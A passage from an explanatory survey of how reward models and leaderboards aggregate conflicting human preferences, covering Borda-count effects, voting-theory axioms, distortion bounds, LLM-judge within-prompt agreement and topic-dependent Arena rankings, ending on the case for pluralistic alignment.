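The theorem assumes that the developer samples every pair of answers equally often, has unlimited data, and lets the score function give any number to any answer. Equal sampling matters in the example because A would get the highest score if users saw A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. The theorem also requires a small penalty on large scores when the loss has no minimum, for instance when one answer wins every comparison.

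Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly. Few raters judge the same answers, and the model has to generalise from one request to another. In a small simulation that met the conditions better, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores followed the Borda count closely and differed from the average value.

### Many mild preferences and a few strong ones

Suppose now that there are only two answers, A and B. For 80% of users, A is better than B by 1 unit, and for the other 20%, B is better by 10 units. If each user's less preferred answer is worth 0, the average value, or expected utility, is 0.8 for A and 2.0 for B. But users choose A 80% of the time, so the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39 points, in favour of A. The gap would be the same if the minority preferred B by 1,000 units.

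Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Some of the answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer answers without this information. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which helps the majority slightly and seriously harms students who needed the grant to afford college. A sentence beginning "If your family has a low income" might serve both groups, but the reward model will give answers that include it a lower score if most customers prefer answers without it.

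Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile, found by ranking it among all the answers for each user and averaging over users. The average reflects only these ranks, not how much each user cares about the difference between answers. A user who could lose a college place because of a bad answer affects the average no more than one who would find it dull, if both move the answer by the same number of ranks.

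When users' values are evenly spaced, the learned order of answers matches the order of their average values. If each journalist and student gives their favourite a value of 1, their second choice 0.5 and their last choice 0, the average values of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, exactly their Borda counts. The two orders also match if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer's value, independently for each answer. The Pell Grant case violates this condition, because users differ far more over answers about the grant than over most others.

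A reward model can give a higher score to an answer with a lower average value, even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher average in every pair. In an example from one of the proofs, 60% of people value one answer at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For a second answer, 90% of people value it at 3 and the others at 1, and everyone values a third answer at 2. The second answer gets a higher score than the first, although the second averages 2.8 and the first averages 6.

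A better training method could not solve this in general. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the other half. B is better on average. If B is instead worth 1 and −3, A is better on average. In both cases, half the users prefer A and half prefer B, so a developer couldn't tell the two cases apart even with unlimited comparisons. Developers would need other evidence of how much each answer matters to users, such as ratings or what happened to the users afterwards.

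### Two instructions in one dataset

Hidden context can also come from the developer. In some comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in others they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair contained a safe answer and a harmful one.

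| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model gave the harmful answer a higher score about seven times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness. However, the researchers had made the instruction harder to infer by using GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. In the original data, most harmful requests came with the harmlessness instruction and most ordinary ones with the helpfulness instruction, so a reward model could guess the instruction from the request. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the context is truly hidden, and also that a request can reveal context that nobody recorded. To address the problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model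 that outputs a spread of scores for each answer.

### When raters gain by misreporting

Borda counts give raters a reason to lie about answers they don't want to win. The journalists already choose A every time, so they can't raise A's score, but they can lower B's by claiming to prefer C to B.

| What users report | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | B |
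| Journalists put C above B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A |
| Journalists and students put C above B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | C |

The lie works if just over a third of the journalists tell it. If the students expect the lie, they can put C first, because they prefer C to A. C then gets the highest score, although every user thinks B is better.

A paid contractor has little reason to misreport their preferences, and a single user among thousands has little influence. An organised group of users, or a company that wants its system to top a leaderboard, has more reason and more influence, but would also need to know roughly how everyone else votes. Other voting rules have similar weaknesses. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a rule picks one winner without using chance, and at least three options can win, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, unless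 one person always decides the result.

### Scores that overrule everyone

Some failures come from limits on the score function. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test training methods against two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that an answer every rater prefers to another gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to follow a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the score function can produce it.

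With an unrestricted score function, Bradley–Terry training satisfies Pareto optimality, because an answer that everyone prefers to another has a higher Borda count. But it violates majority consistency. In the example of the journalists and students, most users prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, but B gets the highest score.

Ge and colleagues study linear scores, which are weighted sums of an answer's features. A reward model's scores are linear if developers train only its final layer and leave the rest of the network fixed. The theorem covers methods that choose the weights by minimising a loss on score differences. Any such method fails both requirements if its loss is lower at some score difference than at zero and is either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions.

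An example with four answers, adapted from the proof, shows how an answer can lose to one that every rater likes less. Two-thirds of raters like technical detail but care three times as much about clarity. The other third dislike detail and don't care about clarity.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Value to two-thirds | Value to one-third | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
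| Q | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers S to R, but the weights that minimise the loss are about 0.34 for detail and 0.19 for clarity, so R gets the higher score. S and R are almost identical, so putting them in the wrong order adds very little to the loss, and it allows a better fit to the comparisons with P and Q. A score function that could score each answer separately would raise S's score.

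The error in this example is tiny and would hardly matter in training. The theorem proves that such errors can occur, not that they are common or large. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, also found that the published proof uses one wrong set of weights, but the theorem still holds once this is corrected.

More flexible score functions don't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width. Their counterexample for polynomials uses more answers as the degree rises, from eight for degree 2 to 14 for degree 3. They note that large groups of raters seldom agree unanimously, so they treat the "voters" as principles such as helpfulness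 and harmlessness. Training could then give the higher score to the less helpful and more toxic of two answers.

Changing the method or the data can help. Ge and colleagues designed a rule for linear scores that meets both requirements, Pareto optimality and majority consistency. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the answer that beats the most others by majority vote, provided that some set of weights can still produce the ranking and the ranking violates no unanimous preference. But it requires the majority's choice on every pair. Hollender and Kraiczy restore Pareto optimality for linear scores by assuming that the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount, though majority consistency can still fail. Nasipuri and colleagues let each answer's score deviate slightly from the weighted sum. On data from a real deliberation exercise,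 the weights from their method violated the two requirements 16% less often than ordinary Bradley–Terry weights.

### How much average value can be lost

Violating a requirement may do little harm if users still receive answers they value. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the harm directly by dividing the highest average value any method could achieve by the average value a given method achieves. They call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the value they could have had.

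Their raters make noisy choices. Each answer has a value between 0 and 1 for each user, and a user chooses A over B with a probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula, after multiplying the difference in value by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably users choose the answer they prefer. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

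D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For the Borda count, and so for Bradley–Terry scores in this setting, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most D².

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee (D) | Upper limit for the Borda count (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

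More reliable raters make the guarantee worse. When choices are noisy, a rater with a mild preference often picks the answer they like less, so vote shares reflect how strong preferences are. That information is lost when choices are nearly certain, because mild and strong preferences then produce the same votes.

In the example of the 80% and the 20%, adding this noise with β = 10, which turns the minority's 10 units into a difference of 1, reduces A's share of choices from 80% to 58%. A still gets the higher score, and users still receive 40% of the average value that B would give them.

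An alternative, Nash learning, trains a language model towards a mixture of answers that no rival beats more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues show that it achieves the best possible distortion guarantee, D, while the Borda count's distortion is at least about twice as high for large β. But Nash learning doesn't help the minority in the example, because with only two answers it also chooses the majority's.

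The difference between the methods can be much larger when training limits how far the language model may move from its starting point. Suppose raters mostly compared two answers with a third, which the chatbot almost never writes. The reward model then fits those comparisons and may get the order of the first two answers wrong, although the chatbot has to choose between them. In such cases the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β, while that of Nash learning stays at D. The example depends on a mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the chatbot is likely to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the two match, as they roughly do when developers collect comparisons of the chatbot's own answers.

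The Borda result also applies to leaderboards, since Chatbot Arena fits the same formula to its votes. The top-ranked system could give users much less value on average than a lower-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues are particularly concerned that the Arena shows new and highly ranked systems more often, because sampling pairs unevenly can make the distortion unbounded.

### The part of the error that more data cannot remove

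Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, approach the problem through prediction. They assume that raters belong to K groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, and that each group makes up at least a share ρ of raters for every request. They prove that the average loss of any single reward model is at least

2ρK × V + H

Here H is the loss that would remain if the developer knew each rater's group and its true scores, and V is the variance between the groups' choice probabilities, averaged over requests. The extra loss grows as the groups differ more, however much data the developer collects.

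The published formula averages each group's probabilities over pairs of answers before taking the variance. Shen and colleagues assume that the two answers in each pair are drawn independently, so every group's average is exactly 50%, V is zero, and the extra loss the formula guarantees is also zero. The proof still works if the variance is taken separately for each pair, and the formula then gives a useful minimum. Suppose one group chooses A over B 90% of the time, and another group of equal size does so 10% of the time. Someone who knew each rater's group could achieve a loss of 0.33. The best a single model can do is predict 50%, with a loss of 0.69. The formula guarantees an extra loss of at least 0.32, and the actual figure is 0.37.

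This extra loss comes from missing information about the rater, not from the Bradley–Terry formula. Any model that isn't given the rater's group has to make the same prediction for both groups, even if it contains a separate set of scores for each. The theorem is therefore a reason to give the model information about the rater or the purpose, not just to use a more flexible formula.

To test how well one score can represent conflicting criteria, Shen and colleagues also trained a single reward model on comparisons made under nine criteria, without indicating which one applied. Its accuracy ranged from 33% on scientific rigour, well below chance, to 88% on humour. They had removed training pairs on which all the criteria agreed, so conflicts were more common than in ordinary data.

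### Feedback from different social groups

These results don't show how much the choice of raters changes a real chatbot. Ali, Zhao and colleagues studied this experimentally in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related requests on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. The 1,761 answers came from a model without safety filtering. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed on roughly 85% of the answers.

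The team then trained seven small and medium-sized language models on feedback from different groups, using a method that applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model without a separate reward model. GPT-4o mini scored the results. Training on women's feedback gave toxicity scores about 3.5 percentage points lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were about 5 points higher with feedback from liberals than from conservatives, and also about 5 points higher with feedback from White participants than from Black participants.

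These differences are consistent but small, and they don't show that one group's feedback is better. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, so they may have seen less to correct. One automated judge also scored every model by the same standard. The experiment didn't test whether Black users would prefer the model trained on Black participants' feedback. Participants also disagreed about toxicity within each group, where Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.33 to 0.44.

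How the researchers combined ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. They trained models on the same toxicity ratings in five forms and measured how much toxicity fell compared with the untrained models.

| Treatment of disagreement | Drop in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Take the first rater's rating | 0.146 |
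| Keep only unanimous answers | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that developers should preserve it. The poor result for unanimous answers is weak evidence for this, because that method discards about 85% of the answers. The comparison between averages and majorities is more informative. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also produces a single number, so the results are evidence against majority voting more than against pooling. An average still changes when one rater in three finds an answer highly toxic, whereas a majority vote ignores that rating. With three raters and five possible ratings, many answers also have no majority.

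### What can be said for a pooled score

A developer still has to choose one default answer for everyone who types the five-word request. In the example with three answers, the Borda winner, B, is a reasonable choice because every user ranks it first or second, whereas 40% rank A last. People who think the majority's favourite should win are asking for a different compromise, which is a separate issue from whether compromise is the right aim at all.

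Every alternative also has faults. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule that combines people's rankings into one, whatever those rankings are, can meet three conditions together. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, it must not let one person decide everything, and its ranking of two options must not depend on how people rank a third. Borda counts violate the last condition, which is why removing C changed the order of A and B. Ge and colleagues' rule violates another common requirement, that if two groups separately produce the same ranking, the combined group should produce it too.

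Maximising average value avoids the Pell Grant problem, but developers would have to find out how strongly people feel and compare that strength between people. Raters could then gain by exaggerating. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the users with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so it undervalues the students who need a grant, but it also limits the influence of a small group that desperately wants the chatbot to repeat its propaganda.

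Pooling also does less harm when people mostly agree. If 80% of users prefer A and 20% prefer B, the model learns to rank A above B, which is wrong about average value only if the minority cares more than four times as much as the majority. If 95% prefer A, the minority has to care more than 19 times as much. Shen and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. On HelpSteer2, where the criteria overlap, a single reward model averaged 76% accuracy, and using several scores with information about the criterion raised this only to 78%. On the nine conflicting criteria, the same change raised accuracy from 66% to 82%.

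## What averages over prompts and datasets conceal

Developers check whether a judge is reliable by measuring how closely its scores follow reference scores across thousands of answers, and they find the best system by combining each system's results over a whole dataset. Both figures average over many requests, so either can be correct and still mislead someone with a narrower decision, such as which of four drafts to send or which system to use for database queries.

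### Agreement between requests and within them

Suppose a judge rates two explanations of p-values and two poems about AI, and a trustworthy reference score exists for each.

| Answer | Judge's score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 90 | 85 |
| Second explanation | 85 | 90 |
| First poem | 40 | 25 |
| Second poem | 35 | 30 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.98, even though the judge prefers the worse explanation and the worse poem. The correlation is high only because the judge correctly scores the explanations above the poems, which doesn't help anyone choose between drafts. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data vanishes or reverses within every group. Assuming that the pooled pattern also holds within each group is a form of the ecological fallacy.

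*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, by Eddie Landesberg, separates the two kinds of agreement by splitting each score into the average for its request and the answer's deviation from that average. In the table, the judge's average is 87.5 for the explanations and 37.5 for the poems, and every deviation is 2.5 points up or down. The overall correlation depends on both parts, while the within-prompt correlation, which is −1 here, depends only on the deviations. Best-of-n selection also depends only on the deviations, because adding 10 points to every answer to a request doesn't change which one scores highest.

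Landesberg applied this method to 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same standing instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge rated each answer from 0 to 100, and the dataset supplied a reference score.

The judge's overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but its within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. Most of the variation lay between requests, whose averages accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Some requests got weaker answers from every system, and the judge could often tell which ones. With these shares, the overall correlation works out as

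r ≈ 0.77 × (correlation between the averages) + 0.22 × (within-prompt correlation)

where 0.77 is √(0.74 × 0.81) and 0.22 is √(0.26 × 0.19). The second term contributes only 0.06 of the 0.47. If the judge had ranked answers to the same request no better than chance, its overall correlation would still have been 0.41. If it had tracked the deviations perfectly, the figure would have risen only to 0.63.

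The gap between the overall correlation and the correlation within prompts should be smaller where answers to the same prompt differ more. Landesberg found this on 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each. Differences among answers to the same problem accounted for 70% of the variance in correctness, and the correlations were 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems.

### How much better than a random pick

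Landesberg measures how much weak within-prompt agreement hurts answer selection by dividing the judge's gain over a random pick by the gain from a perfect pick. This ratio, called recovery, is 0% for a judge that does no better than chance and 100% for one that always picks the best answer.

In the paper's example, four answers to one request have values of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Picking the best answer yields 0.90, and picking at random yields 0.74 on average. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system has to choose at random, so recovery is zero. A judge that always picked the second-best answer would do even worse, because 0.70 is below the random average.

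On the 5,000 requests, recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

If quality and scores followed bell curves and no scores tied, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation. Measured in standard deviations from the mean, an answer's expected quality would be its score times the correlation, and the top score would, on average, be as far above the mean as the top quality. A correlation of 0.27 would therefore give a recovery of 27%, six percentage points more than the judge achieved. Landesberg attributes the shortfall partly to ties. The judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in only 16%.

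The judge used only about 20 different scores, but the ties come more from how often it repeated a few of them. In a simulation with a fixed amount of noise, Landesberg found that reducing a continuous scale to 20 steps lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed a public sample of what appears to be the same data and found that 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

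Landesberg also had the judge compare two answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced the share of ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the separate ratings had tied but the reference scores differed, direct comparison picked the better answer 78.5% of the time, so the judge could evidently detect many differences that its ratings did not show.

The results on these pairs are flattering because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, and choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four. When judges compared every pair among four answers, they did worse than when they rated each answer separately. On 100 requests, GPT-4.1 mini recovered 12.3% from comparisons and 26.2% from ratings. On 40 requests, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% from comparisons and 79.8% from ratings. The comparisons also used more than twice as much text as the ratings.

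Five judges that rated answers to a shared set of 500 requests varied widely.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

All five judges' scores matched the reference scores less closely within requests than overall, though GPT-5.2 still recovered most of the possible gain. Newer models have since replaced all five, so current judges may do better.

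A developer can also raise the overall correlation without improving the judge. Landesberg rescaled the five judges' scores to fit the reference scores while keeping their order. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because the same answers still came top. Adding a deliberately bad fifth answer to each request raised the main judge's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the other four answers apart.

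Chatbots that use best-of-n selection usually choose among drafts from one model, not answers from several. Landesberg tried this on 24 requests and found an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of only 2.2%. With so few requests, the recovery figure could easily have come out much higher or lower.

### Whose judgement the reference scores record

The study's main limit is that it is unclear what its reference scores measure. Landesberg used the scores supplied with the dataset and says they only approximate true quality. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what seems to be the same dataset, with 4,961 Arena requests and the same systems. There, the reference scores are GPT-5's ratings, and the judge is GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper model. Sood reports that the two models have the same roles in the public sample, but Landesberg's later paper names GPT-5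 as the judge.

Two of the later paper's results fit the earlier description better. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% in the small test with four answers, nearly four times the figure for the main judge. GPT-5.2 agreed with the reference scores far more closely than any other judge in the table, as expected if a closely related model had produced them. The correlation of 0.47 may therefore measure a small model's agreement with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5's agreement with people.

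The arithmetic of the decomposition and the advice to test a judge on the decision it will make both hold no matter who supplied the labels. The size of the gap could be different, however, if the judge were compared with human votes. If the voters wanted different things, a smaller share of the variance might also lie between requests.

Even with a within-prompt correlation of 1, the journalist and the student would still get the same explanation of p-values, because the measure uses only one reference score per answer.

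### A different mix and a different winner

Leaderboards average over requests to rank systems, and the mix of requests can decide which system wins. If one system wins 60% of its comparisons with a rival on coding requests and 35% on everything else, it wins most comparisons overall only when coding makes up more than 60% of the requests.

| Share of coding requests | Calculation | Overall win rate |
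|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 35% | 52.5% |
| 30% | 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 35% | 42.5% |

The system beats its rival on the first mix of requests and loses on the second, although the votes are the same. The winner changes when coding makes up 60% of requests. Each average is correct for a different population of requests. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, argue that an evaluation should therefore state which population its score is meant to describe. They borrow the idea from guidelines for clinical trials, which require researchers to define exactly what they want to estimate.

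Simpson's paradox can also arise on a leaderboard if systems face different mixes of requests. Suppose a second system is worse than the first at both coding and other work, and wins 55% of coding comparisons and 30% of others against the same rival. If 80% of its comparisons are about coding, it wins 50% overall. If only 30% of the first system's comparisons are about coding, the first system wins 42.5% overall and looks worse despite being better at both kinds of work. Chatbot Arena reduces this risk by assigning systems to requests at random, which gives them similar mixes, but those mixes may not suit a particular reader of the leaderboard.

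### What Arena visitors ask about

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how much the mix of prompts matters. They analysed 135,634 votes on 53 systems, collected between April and July 2025 by LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called. They used language models to help sort the requests into 400 small clusters and then into 53 broader topics, and corrected the groupings by hand.

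Programming accounted for about 30% of requests, probably because many visitors were software developers or worked on AI. Over 1,000 requests were just greetings, such as "hi there", and visitors still chose a winner 79% of the time. Visitors asked 205 times how many r's are in "strawberry". A ranking that counts every vote equally gives a vote on a greeting the same weight as a vote on legal advice.

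Jung and colleagues ranked the systems by win rate within each topic and compared each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage, but only 0.76 for simple factual questions, 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. Servers and web pages are both software topics, so even a separate coding leaderboard would combine requests that favour different systems.

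None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Jung and colleagues used a language model to explain the votes, and its explanation was Claude's correctness and precision with structured data. This is plausible, but the voters themselves didn't give this reason. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics.

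The votes also mix different standards. Jung and colleagues studied 2,143 comparisons of answers to mathematics questions with a definite answer, where two language models agreed about which answers were correct. When only one answer was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. When both were correct, voters still picked a winner in 56% of cases, presumably for reasons such as length or layout. A win in mathematics can therefore mean that a system answered correctly when its opponent did not, or that voters preferred how it presented an equally correct answer.

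An average score is likely to combine opposing judgements when the questions are political. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 requests about political or historical disputes, such as whether Israel or Palestine is in the right. Only 6% of the answers took a position. In 81 comparisons where the voter picked a winner, one answer took a position and the other presented several views. The answer that took a position won 54% of the time.

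The difference is not statistically significant. The reported p-value of 0.25 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for the position-taking answers is 44% to 65%, so the data are also consistent with a clear preference for them. Jung and colleagues suggest that the rankings on such topics could change depending on who votes. A result near 50% could come from strongly divided voters or from indifferent ones, and the analysis doesn't compare voters with different views.

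*compar:IA* (2026) reports the same influences on the French government's arena, which collects votes on chatbots' answers in French. It states that the kinds of requests, the user population and people's choice to take part all affect the arena's data, and it calls the leaderboard positions "indicative rather than definitive".

### How uncertain the smaller rankings are

Splitting the votes by topic gives a more relevant ranking but leaves fewer votes for each system. If the votes in Jung and colleagues' data were spread evenly, each of the 53 systems would have about 97 comparisons per topic, or about 70 after removing ties. A win rate based on 70 comparisons has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A system would have only about 13 comparisons in each of the 400 small clusters.

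Noise alone can therefore lower a topic's rank correlation with the overall table. Jung and colleagues reduced this problem by pulling win rates from small samples towards the average, but some of the difference between 0.60 and 0.93 may still be noise. The rise of three related Claude models on the same topic is harder to explain as noise, because random errors would seldom favour one family so strongly.

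Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate how far such votes can determine a ranking. They give each system a basic score and add or subtract a fixed amount for each of ten tags a request may carry, such as "code", "creativity" or "real world". They use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the differences between systems into predicted votes. For each type of request, they identify which differences could be due to chance and report a range of ranks that fits the data.

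They applied the method to ten systems, using about 140,000 votes from the Arena. The table gives the best estimate of each rank, with the 95% range in brackets.

| System | Complex coding requests | Creative requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 2nd (1–3) | 9th (4–10) |
| Grok-4 | 10th (10 only) | 1st (1 only) |

These two systems clearly swap places, so no overall ranking of them could suit both programmers and novelists. Many other differences were too uncertain to support choosing one system over another. For requests tagged only as problem solving, DeepSeek-R1 came first and Amazon Nova eighth, but their plausible ranks ran from 1 to 8 and from 1 to 10. In an older set of about 55,000 votes, the method couldn't establish any order among five systems for requests longer than 1,127 tokens (roughly 800 words).

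The ranges depend on the assumption that the effects of tags add up, so that the "creativity" tag, for example, changes a system's score by the same amount whether the request is for a poem or a computer game. If the tags interact, the ranges for combined types, including the single ranks given for Grok-4, could be too narrow.

### A leaderboard for every request

Some kinds of request are too rare for separate rankings. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SQL, a language for querying databases, which accounts for 0.6% of Arena requests. A stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so an SQL leaderboard would require roughly 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total. A leaderboard for one kind of SQL query would need many more.

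They solve this by predicting a leaderboard from the wording of the request. They train a small language model on votes, much as developers train a reward model, but it reads only the request, not the answers, and outputs a number for each system. Because it learns from similar requests, it can rank systems for a request that nobody has sent before.

Frick and colleagues trained models on up to 1.5 million votes covering 130 systems and tested them on 41,507 other votes. The overall leaderboard predicted these votes only slightly better than giving every outcome the same probability. The best request-specific model beat the leaderboard by several times that margin. They ranked systems for a whole category, such as mathematics or requests in Chinese, by averaging the predictions over its requests. Using 100 to 250 requests was enough to get close to the ranking from actual votes.

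Frick and colleagues also built a router, a program that sends each request to the system with the highest predicted score. In January 2025, the best version reached first place on Chatbot Arena with 1,389 points, 25 more than the best single system available to it. A 25-point lead means winning only about 54% of comparisons, but the lead grew to 51 points when they compared each system's weakest category. The router wrote no answers of its own, so its lead came from differences between requests, which the overall ranking hides.

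### When an overall average is enough

An overall average is the right figure for some decisions. A company choosing one system for all its customer enquiries needs to know how well each system does across them, not which is best at each kind. If its records show the mix of enquiries, it can weight the results to match. Jung and colleagues built a tool for this that lets users choose topics from the LMArena data, weight them and see the new ranking. Ten practitioners tried it in interviews, which can show how people use such a tool but not whether they choose better systems as a result.

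Averaging also makes imperfect judges more useful for comparing systems. If a judge's errors are random and independent, an average of 5,000 scores has about one-seventieth the error of a single score. A judge can therefore rank systems well even if it is poor at choosing between four drafts they wrote. Landesberg accepts that overall measures can be appropriate for ranking systems.

In Landesberg and Narayan's study, the unadjusted averages of a cheap judge put 90.9% of pairs of systems in the same order as GPT-5's ratings did. However, one of the five systems was deliberately bad, and it appeared in four of the ten pairs. If the judge always ordered those four correctly, it was right about 85% of the time on the other six. One of those six compared two copies of the same system, so its correct order was largely a matter of chance.

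Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias. A judge biased towards long answers will favour a wordy system however many requests it scores. In the same study, the usual 95% confidence intervals around the judge's unadjusted averages never contained GPT-5's average, because they accounted for random error but not for the judge's bias. The averages were accurate enough to rank most of the systems, but not to show how good any of them was.

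For a specialised use, the choice between an overall ranking and a topic ranking depends on how much the systems differ. With 70 votes per system, a topic ranking can reliably separate win rates of 60% and 35%, but not 52% and 48%. When differences are that small, the overall ranking may be a better guide because it uses far more votes, even though some of them concern other kinds of work.

### The same request from different users

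Splitting votes by topic, or even by request, still averages over the people who sent each request. Suppose half the people who send the p-value request are journalists and half are students, and one system always writes something like answer A while another always writes something like answer B. If the first system wins 90% of the journalists' votes and 10% of the students', it wins 50% overall. A leaderboard for that request would show a tie, although nearly every user had a clear preference.

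More votes would make the 50% more precise but wouldn't reveal the two groups. Frick and colleagues' model can't separate them either, because its only input is the request, so it predicts the same ranking for everyone who types the same five words.

Frick and colleagues propose personalised leaderboards, which average the predictions over the requests a user has sent before. If the student has asked mostly statistics questions, the leaderboard might recommend a system that writes technical answers. But the ranking would still reflect how voters in general judge answers to such questions, so a student who wanted simpler explanations than most would get the same recommendation. Avelar Menendez and colleagues leave users' own preferences to future work.

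## The pluralist case against a single standard of quality

If the journalist and the student swapped jobs, they would probably swap their preferences between the two explanations of p-values. Other disagreements don't depend on circumstances. Suppose two people ask a chatbot, "Should my mother move in with me or into a care home?" Their mothers need the same care, and the askers have the same income, working hours and space at home. One believes that children owe their parents care at home, and the other believes that neither generation should have to give up its independence. Advice that suits one may seem callous or oppressive to the other.

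Research on pluralistic alignment, the aim of building AI systems that serve people with differing values and needs, starts from cases like this. The argument against a single standard of quality has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People reasonably differ in their values.
2. How good an answer is depends partly on those values.
3. A single standard therefore favours some people's values over others'.
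4. So developers should not train or judge AI systems by a single standard.

### From differing values to an unfair standard

The differences have to be reasonable, because a disagreement caused by a mistake calls for correcting the mistake rather than adopting several standards. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which supplied much of the field's vocabulary, cites political philosophers such as Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls, who thought that well-informed people would keep disagreeing about how to live.

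Values affect the quality of answers to some requests more than others. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A question about the legal notice period for a tenancy has a correct answer, while the question about the mother has several reasonable ones.

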